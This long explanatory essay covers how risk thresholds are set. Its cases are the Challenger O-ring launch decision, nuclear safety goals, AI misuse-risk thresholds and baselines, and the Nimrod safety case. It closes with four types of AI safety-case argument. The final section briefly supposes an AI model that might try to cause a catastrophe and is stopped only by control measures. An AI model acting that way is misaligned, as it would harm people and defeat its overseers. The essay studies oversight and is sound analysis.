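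Finally, a trial needs a board that can act on what it sees. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) recommends that members be independent of the sponsor and have full access to the unmasked data. Independent experts can be hard to find, because the people who know most about a treatment have often worked with its maker. Ellenberg mentions a trial of Vioxx, a painkiller later withdrawn because of its effects on the heart, in which the board's chair had significant financial ties to the manufacturer. Nobody can prove that these ties affected how he read the safety data. A company could avoid this doubt by choosing somebody else, which is much easier than predicting, ten years ahead, when a drug's side effects will appear.

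## The Challenger launch: a limit drawn from too little data

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had recommended waiting for warmer weather, because the rubber seals in the joints might not work in the cold. NASA had written go/no-go criteria for launch, but none covered the temperature of the joints. The people involved had to settle on a limit in one evening, using the record of 24 earlier flights and some laboratory tests. They had no control group for comparison, as a clinical trial would.

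### The criteria NASA had written

NASA called its go/no-go rules launch commit criteria. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, listed several weather criteria in his testimony, which appears in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). They set limits for air temperature (31°F), crosswinds on the runway, and wind and waves where ships would recover the boosters.

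Managers applied two of these criteria the day before the accident. They called off a launch planned for 27 January because of crosswinds. That night they learned that the weather in the recovery area was outside the limits, but this criterion was advisory and required only a discussion. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, decided to go ahead.

The joints had no temperature limit partly because their designers never expected hot gas to reach the seals. Workers at the launch site stacked each booster from steel segments and sealed the "field joints" between them with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, behind a layer of putty. When the fuel ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to spring outward within a fraction of a second to close the gap. Engineers spent years arguing over whether the backup ring would still work once the joint opened.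 According to the Rogers Commission, their analysis in 1982 and 1983 considered the shape of the metal parts but not how cold affects rubber.

The boosters also had a specified temperature range of 40°F to 90°F, but people disagreed about what it applied to. Mulloy took it to mean the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F that night. Allan McDonald, who represented the boosters' maker at the launch site, thought this interpretation was absurd. He argued that such a large mass of fuel insulates itself so well that several hours at 100 degrees below zero would cool it by only a few degrees. He believed the limit should apply to every part of the booster.

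On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured the boosters' surface temperatures with an infrared thermometer and got about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The joint that failed was also near the bottom of the right booster. The Rogers Commission found that the team did not report the readings because no launch criterion covered surface temperature.

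By then there was evidence that cold mattered. In January 1985, flight 51-C had launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and gas had blown soot past primary rings in both boosters. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. Thiokol sent Marshall the results in August 1985. Ten days later, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters, without proposing a temperature limit, that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak check, were clean and squeezed the rings tightly enough.

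### The teleconference

On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F for the launch planned for the next morning. At 8:45 that evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a conference call with NASA staff at Marshall, in Alabama, and at the launch site in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that cold would harden the rings and thicken the grease around them, so they would take longer to close the gap. He later compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the backup to work.

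Boisjoly's main evidence was the soot on flight 51-C. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also let soot past a primary ring. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the temperature calculated for 51-C.

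Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the day before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He said the shuttle might not fly until April with a 53°F limit. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Mulloy's warning about April looks exaggerated. A limit set at the temperature of the coldest earlier flight would have allowed all 24 previous launches, including three in January or February. His complaint about procedure was more reasonable, since a launch team that let anyone add a criterion the night before would struggle to launch anything. But he assumed that the existing criteria covered the situation, and the people who wrote them had never considered cold joints.

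Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. They told NASA that temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive. They said a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the backup would be in position if it did not. Neither Aldrich nor the launch director learned of the engineers' objections before the launch.

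The 53°F limit was easy to attack. It was the temperature of NASA's coldest earlier flight, not necessarily the point where the danger began, and that flight had suffered the worst leak yet seen in a field joint. If the coldest earlier flight had been at 60°F, the same reasoning would have produced a limit of 60°F. Lund later said the engineers did not know how much further below 53°F they could go. That was a good reason not to launch more than 20 degrees colder, but it did not show that 53°F was safe. McDonald could see why NASA questioned 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F.

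The managers did have some evidence from colder conditions. In two tests at 30°F, a full-size O-ring had sealed against pressurised gas. But the tests used a special device instead of a real joint, and the coldest firing of a complete motor that Mulloy knew of was at 40°F.

### Proving safety and proving danger

Thiokol normally had to satisfy NASA that its boosters were ready to launch, but that evening its staff came to believe they had to prove the boosters would fail. Lund told the Rogers Commission that he recognised the switch only several days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal, and McDonald testified that NASA had asked for more data to show that temperature was a serious concern.

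Nobody could have supplied that proof, because cold joints don't always fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held during the fatal launch. Everybody on the call could agree that the data were inconclusive, which would have delayed the launch under the usual standard but allowed it to go ahead under the reversed one.

The same thing happened the next morning with ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, feared the engines might throw ice against its heat-resistant tiles. Its managers told NASA they could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a "no-go", because Rockwell usually expressed such objections more firmly. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but found that NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that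 the launch was unsafe.

### What the earlier flights showed

During the discussion, managers compared the temperatures of earlier flights that had damaged O-rings. Seven had field-joint damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures show no obvious pattern, and the flights at 53°F and 75°F had the most damaged rings. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of what the managers had missed. Cherry reprints their introduction in *Challenger* and wonders whether the managers would have seen the trend if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

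The comparison left out the flights without damage because people thought those flights contributed no information about temperature. But a list of damaged flights cannot show how often damage occurs at a given temperature. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be a 1 in 253 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

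A change in leak checks could also explain the damage on the cold flights. From February 1984, technicians checked the field joints with air at higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. But of the 15 flights since the change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the probability that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged is 1 in 91.

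Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. Let p be the probability of damage to one primary ring and T the joint temperature in °F. Fitting the model to the list of 23 flights in Simonoff (1999) gives

log( p / (1 − p) ) = 5.085 − 0.1156 T

so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12%. The table applies this to the six primary rings in a shuttle's field joints.

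| Joint temperature | Probability of damage per ring | Expected damaged rings, out of 6 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 | 0.05–0.5 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 | 0.4–1.6 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.3 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 | 1.0–5.9 |

The commission put Challenger's joint temperature at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data. At that temperature, the interval for the number of damaged rings runs from one to nearly all six. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the relationship seen between 53°F and 81°F continues unchanged in the cold. If rubber stiffens abruptly below some temperature, flights above that temperature could not reveal it. The model also treats the six rings on a flight as independent, although they share the same weather.

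All seven flights with damaged rings had returned safely, so a damaged ring did not necessarily mean disaster. The risk to the crew also depended on how often gas would get past the primary ring and the backup would then fail, which was hard to estimate because no field joint had ever failed completely. Dalal and his colleagues estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. To express their uncertainty about the 31°F figure, they also calculated a probability distribution for it, with a mean of about 16%.

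If someone had produced this analysis during the teleconference, it would have given NASA a strong reason to wait, though not proof that the joint would fail. On these figures, Challenger would probably have survived, but the risk of killing the seven people aboard was roughly one in eight. Waiting would have done little more than delay the launch.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The managers had grown calm about damaged O-rings over several years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced this history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organisation gradually come to treat as normal what outsiders would see as a clear departure from its standards. The original standard was that hot gas should not touch the rings at all.

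| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Did not raise it at the next flight's readiness reviews |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Accepted it, because predicted erosion was at most 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 (51-C) | Soot past primary rings in both boosters, and the first sign of heat on a backup ring | Called the risk acceptable |
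| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup had eroded too | Blamed the leak check, raised its pressure and kept flying |

At each step, engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted. The limit adopted in 1984 left a margin of about 5%, and a year later a ring eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy then imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flights until engineers had resolved the problem or explained why it would not recur. He could also waive it, and did so for the next six flights and for Challenger.

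Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight. A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

Vaughan expected to write about managers who broke safety rules, but she told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that what she had taken for violations were consistent with NASA's rules. For example, the rules allowed waivers, and managers signed them. Her account also explains why people who didn't want to cut corners went along, including Thiokol engineers who had agreed to earlier flights.

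However, managers did break at least one rule. NASA required its centres to report launch constraints to the programme's management, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system also recorded the O-ring problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. Thiokol had asked for the closure while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did so because he was asked to. The standard seems to have loosened mostly through steps the rules allowed, but the failure to report made the change harder for anyone outside the booster project to notice.

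### Schedule pressure and hindsight

The commission put more emphasis on pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly also thought the managers were under a lot of pressure. Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy described the discussion as typical of those before other launches, though both men had an interest in playing down the pressure.

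Vaughan's explanation also allows for pressure. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure among the causes of normalization, along with poor communication and workplace culture. But pressure alone does not explain why NASA called off the launch on 27 January, when the schedule was just as tight. The wind that afternoon exceeded a written limit on crosswinds. The joints had no such limit, so managers who wanted to launch had more room to argue.

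Another objection is that the warnings look decisive only because the shuttle was lost. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission held that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan was wary of such judgements and studied documents from before the accident first, then interviewed people at NASA. Rockwell's warning about ice that morning supports her caution. It sounded much like Thiokol's warning, but the commission determined that ice had not caused the accident. Managers had no reliable way to tell which warning would prove correct.

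Not all of the criticism depends on hindsight, though. In July 1985 Boisjoly had written to Lund that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives. The bench tests and nearly all the flight data were also available before the teleconference, although neither Thiokol nor NASA had analysed the full record. Although they could not have known that Challenger would be lost, they could have seen that they had no evidence from a flight anywhere near that cold. The decisions of the previous year are harder to excuse than those of the final evening, because after 51-C NASA and Thiokol had twelve months and nine more flights in which to set a temperature limit without a shuttle waiting on the pad.

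## Nuclear power's limits on risk, and the attempt to set them for AI

The engineers on the Challenger call argued about a temperature because nobody had decided how much risk to the crew was acceptable. Nuclear regulators eventually set limits on risk itself, such as how often a reactor core may melt, and calculated whether plants met them. Some AI researchers want similar limits for frontier models.

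Nuclear regulators took about thirty years to set numerical limits on risk. Britain began supplying nuclear electricity to its grid in 1956, and the United States followed in 1957. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1956 that it wanted the probability of a dangerous accident kept to an "acceptable minimum". It gave no figure, because engineers could not yet estimate such probabilities. Instead, they imagined severe accidents and designed plants to withstand them, with several layers of protection in case one failed. This approach is called defence in depth.

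Individual experts proposed numerical limits on risk from 1967 onwards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over US reactor safety in the 1970s, adopted none until after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. It published its final safety goals in August 1986. Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), first published its principles for assessing reactors in 1979 and followed them with limits on risk in 1988. By then both countries had decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators failed.

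### The American safety goals

The NRC's 1986 policy has two goals in words. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no worse than that of generating electricity in other practical ways. Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
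- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

In the 1980s, accidents killed about 4 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the limits come to roughly 4 in 10 million and 2 in a million.

The NRC chose 0.1% by judgement. It thought this was low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry, and added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, had proposed 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed person, while Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute had proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million. The limit's strictness also depended on the distance over which risk was averaged. The NRC's earlier drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which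 would have made the limit easier to meet, because most of those people live too far away to receive much radiation.

The drafts also said that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The NRC left this figure out of the 1986 policy, but in 1990 its commissioners called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules meant to prevent accidents. If 100 reactors only just met it, there would be about one such melt among them every century.

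Another limit proposed in the 1986 policy proved unusable. It held that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but the policy didn't define a large release. NRC staff tried to define it as an amount that could promptly kill at least one person at a typical site. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve, and the commissioners let them stop trying.

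### How probabilistic risk assessment works

To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, 100 identical reactors would have to run for about 300 years without a single case. Because nobody can wait that long, probabilistic risk assessment calculates the frequency of a rare accident from more common events that people can count.

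Analysts start with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and draw an event tree that branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities along each branch, then add up the results for the branches that end in core damage.

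As an example with invented figures, suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, the operators have a one in ten chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage by this route is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

or once in a million years. But multiplying the two generator figures assumes that the generators fail independently. If a tenth of the failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, both will fail about one time in 1,000, and core damage will happen about once in 100,000 years. One assumption has changed the answer tenfold.

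The last step is to multiply by the chance that the containment building also fails. After giving up on a limit for large releases, NRC staff proposed to rely on the core-damage figure and a limit on this chance. The NRC's advisory committee put that limit at one in ten. A plant that barely met both would have a large release once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the 1986 policy proposed.

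Human error is especially hard to include in a risk calculation. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) points out that the operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators disabled a series of safety devices to run a test. A single misunderstanding can defeat several layers of protection that the calculation treats as separate. HSE, the regulator, thought such errors were too rare to estimate reliably for any particular plant design. It judged that these human factors would raise the likelihood of a large release by less than a factor of ten, which is a reasonable expert opinion but not a measurement.

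The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full risk assessment of American reactors, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group endorsed the method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident two months later partly vindicated the study, because it involved small leaks and operator error, which the study had identified as major sources of risk. An assessment can therefore show engineers where a plant is weak even if its estimate of the overall risk is unreliable.

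### Why the goals did not decide licences

The NRC never made its safety goals the sole test for a licence. During a two-year trial that began in 1983, it barred their use in licensing. Under the 1986 policy, they could be one factor in a decision but could not replace the detailed regulations on design, testing and operation. In 1990 the commissioners said the results of risk assessments were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

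The calculations were also incomplete. The NRC acknowledged that a plant's safety depends heavily on how well people run it, which nobody could quantify in the same way as equipment failures. In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage from the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. That exclusion is a problem for anyone copying the approach for AI, because many of the harms developers worry about most, such as biological attacks, are deliberate.

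The NRC used the goals mainly to judge its own rules. If plants that followed the regulations would still miss the goals, the regulations were too weak. Travers (2001), then the NRC's executive director for operations, says in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy chiefly influenced the guidelines for backfits, which are improvements the NRC orders at existing plants. An error in a risk estimate does less damage when the goals are used this way, because the plant still has to meet all the other requirements.

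### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

HSE wrote its paper because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, thought the public had too little information about how regulators judged nuclear risk. The paper calls a risk "tolerable" if people live with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep reducing it, and "acceptable" if they are content to leave it as it is.

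| Yearly risk of death to one person | Meaning in British practice |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should ordinarily bear |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE based the first figure on the most dangerous jobs that large groups of people already did, such as mining at the coalface. It divided that figure by ten for the public, which gave about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The third figure came from a later inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, and HSE adopted it partly because new stations could meet it. The limits therefore reflect what risks people already put up with and what engineers could build.

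Between the highest and lowest limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It has to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and HSE expects it to spend more relative to that reduction when the risk is higher. A measure that costs £3 million and prevents £1 million of harm might be compulsory near the upper limit and unnecessary near the lower one. HSE can enforce this because a reactor shut down for its periodic inspection cannot restart without consent from HSE's inspectors.

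This arrangement copes with moderate uncertainty better than a single limit does. If analysts put the risk to a neighbour at 1 in 50,000 and could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true figure is still between the limits, and the operator must still keep reducing the risk. Critics of ALARP complain that it is vague and can discourage innovation. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since it leaves room for judgement where the numbers are least reliable, but the approach works only if the regulator knows enough to challenge the operator's judgement.

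### From risk limits to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues take the NRC's indirect use of its goals as a precedent for their proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. One of their arguments is that this makes thresholds more consistent across different dangers. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing, but it can compare the two risks if it states both in expected deaths or dollars. A limit on risk also lets developers find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

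Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them. This weakens the argument from consistency, because two risks stated in the same units can be compared only if the estimates are about equally reliable. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps leading to an attack, so that no single person controls the result and conveniently low estimates are harder to produce.

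Someone also has to choose how much risk to allow. Many regulators have copied limits from other industries, and a common limit on the risk to any one person is 1 in a million a year. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a probability of 1 in a million a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels require 1 in 100 billion. Dutch nuclear guidance lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Extending that formula to a catastrophe with a million deaths would give a limit of 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, and nobody could show that an AI model met it.

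What a risk limit covers can matter as much as how high it is set. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapons project that took several years. American regulators once set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch, at 30 in a million each, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI developers mostly judge each danger separately, so a model could pass every test and still pose a large total risk.

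*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for errors in the estimates. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, but warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often leave out the margin, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one.

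### A toy model of the risk from misuse

A simple calculation shows how broad the range can be. Suppose a regulator wants to limit the risk that an AI model helps somebody carry out a catastrophic attack. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task, so an uplift of 3 means that attackers with the model succeed three times as often. Then

added risk = attempts per year × baseline chance of success × (uplift − 1)

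where the baseline is the chance of success without the model. Subtracting 1 leaves out the attacks that would have succeeded anyway. The figures below are invented, but each range is narrow enough that experts could plausibly disagree across it.

| Case | Attempts per year | Baseline chance of success | Uplift | Added successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1.5 | 0.000005 |
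| Middle | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Highest | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.9 |

Suppose the limit is 0.0001 a year, the same number as the NRC's benchmark for core damage. The lowest result is one-twentieth of that limit and the highest is 9,000 times the limit, so no one could use it to decide whether to release the model, even though it is precise.

Testing the model more thoroughly would not solve the problem. Even if a perfect experiment showed that the uplift was exactly 2, the added risk would still lie anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.1, because most of the uncertainty is about how many people will try and how often they would succeed without the model. Deriving a capability threshold from the risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues propose, has the same problem. With the lowest figures for attempts and baseline chance, the regulator could allow an uplift of 11, which could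 permit almost any model. With the highest, it could allow only 1.001, which could permit almost none.

A regulator could compare the average of the possible results with its limit, as the NRC does, but the verdict would again depend on how likely it considered the highest case. If the lowest and highest cases were the only possibilities, the average would meet the limit only if the regulator put the probability of the highest case below about 1 in 9,500.

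The formula also assumes that the model does not change how many people attempt an attack. If the model doubled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, successful attacks would quadruple, and the added risk would be three times what the formula gives. Nuclear analysts can narrow such ranges by counting thousands of equipment failures, but there is no comparable record of attempted catastrophic attacks.

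Researchers have begun to build more detailed risk models. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method, published by Murray and colleagues in 2025, in which analysts choose a few representative scenarios, break each into steps, and estimate the probability of every step without AI. The analysts then use AI models' benchmark scores to judge how much AI changes each probability, and combine the results. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. Cybercrime is a sensible place to start because it is common enough to provide data. Breaking an attack into steps also lets critics see which assumption they disagree with. For rarer harms, however, analysts still have to rely on expert opinion for most of the steps, and the total can look much more precise than their knowledge justifies.

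### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The toy model measures marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. This is often the right measure, because a company should not have to answer for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

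But "without it" can mean several things. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, with the world at an earlier date, with their own previous model and with competitors' models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 100 attempts a year, a new model would give each a 5 in 100,000 chance of success, and the limit is 0.001 added successful attacks a year.

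| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | Added successful attacks per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | Stop |
| The company's previous model | 3 in 100,000 | 0.002 | Stop |
| A rival's best model | 4.5 in 100,000 | 0.0005 | Release |

The company can pass by choosing the third baseline, even if everyone agrees on every other number. A fair argument for that choice is that holding back the new model prevents few attacks if attackers can already use the rival's. But the rival can make the same argument about its next release. After ten releases that each added 0.0005, the yearly number of successful attacks would have risen by 0.005, five times the limit, even though every company had complied. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they compared each new case of O-ring damage with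 damage they had already accepted.

Companies might go further and include in the baseline the models they expect their rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before general-purpose AI existed, would not rise with each release, but a careful company might then fail the test because of help that other companies' models already provide. A regulator could limit the combined risk from all models and divide the allowed risk among developers, which no single developer has the authority to do.

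## Safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and frontier AI

A regulator can set a limit on risk, but somebody then has to show that a particular system meets it. Several British industries use safety cases to do this. Defence Standard 00-56, the British military's standard on safety management, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The developer or operator makes the argument, and a regulator or customer decides whether to accept it. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988.

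### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a town wants to open a frozen lake to skaters on Saturday. It claims that the ice will safely hold 200 people. Its argument has three steps, and each needs evidence. A good reviewer checks the evidence and also asks how a step could be wrong even if the evidence is accurate.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | How the step could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
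| Ice 20 cm thick will hold 200 people | Published load tests | The tests used clear ice, and this ice is full of snow |
| The ice is at least 20 cm thick wherever people will skate | 30 drilled holes, the thinnest showing 21 cm | A stream enters the lake between two of the holes |
| The ice will not thaw before Saturday evening | A forecast of −6°C | The forecast changes on Friday |

A fixed rule might close the lake if the ice at any hole were thinner than 20 cm. With a safety case, the town could open it at 17 cm if it admitted only 50 people and roped off the mouth of the stream. The person who wrote the requirement didn't need to know about the stream, because the people who know the lake have to deal with it. Safety cases are attractive for a new technology mainly because less has to be fixed in advance and two systems can be safe for different reasons.

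But the reviewer still has to decide whether 30 holes are enough and how small a chance of somebody falling through is acceptable. Operators in Britain's nuclear industry know what they have to demonstrate, because the regulator has published limits on risk. Without such limits, whether a system is safe enough depends on the reviewer's judgment.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. If NASA had required one for launching Challenger in the cold, Thiokol's inconclusive data would have counted against the launch.

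### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over southern Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto an exposed part of a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over twenty years. The original design, from about 1969, included a duct that carried hot air between the engines. Engineers connected a further cooling system to it in about 1979 and fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the aircraft had flown in that condition ever since.

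The Nimrod also had a safety case, finished the year before the accident. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases, identifying the hazards and assessing them. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod did the third, dealing with the hazards that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of them, H73, was the risk of fire from the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave its customer the impression at meetings in 2004 that the job was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ had not read them properly either, but it supported the sign-off. The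 ministry's team then worked through the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise had been undermined by the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Nearly everyone involved believed this, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was real evidence of safety, but it was weak evidence about a rare fire, and for much of that time the aircraft did not have its permanent refuelling equipment. NASA's managers had similarly relied on 24 successful shuttle launches.

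Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his claim is better supported by the records than most claims of this kind. The analysts had already numbered the hazard and entered it in the log. They could have assessed it without any new science by properly checking where the fuel pipes ran in relation to the duct.

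### Haddon-Cave's reforms

Several of Haddon-Cave's recommendations concerned who decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. He wanted an independent authority for military airworthiness, staffed by people whose careers did not depend on budgets and delivery dates, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He blamed years of cuts and reorganisation for drawing attention away from safety, so a better template for safety cases would not have been enough.

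Safety cases had become long, obscure and remote from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and companies often produced them mainly to show that they had complied. He proposed that they should be succinct, written in-house where possible, accessible, proportionate to the risk, easy to understand and light on paperwork. He also suggested renaming them "risk cases" so that their authors would start from what could go wrong.

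Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took this last point further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it is not. Renaming the safety case would not do much to correct this bias, but having someone else argue that the system is unsafe might, provided that person has the time and access to do it well.

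### Four arguments that an AI model is safe

AI researchers took up safety cases knowing some of this history. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe, but it will behave as its developers intend.
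- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

The arguments become harder to support roughly in that order. A developer can back a claim of inability with tests, but those tests don't support the claim for a more capable model. A claim of trustworthiness requires evidence about how a model would behave in situations that nobody can safely stage. Deference to advisers has the same difficulty, because someone must first establish that the advisers are trustworthy.

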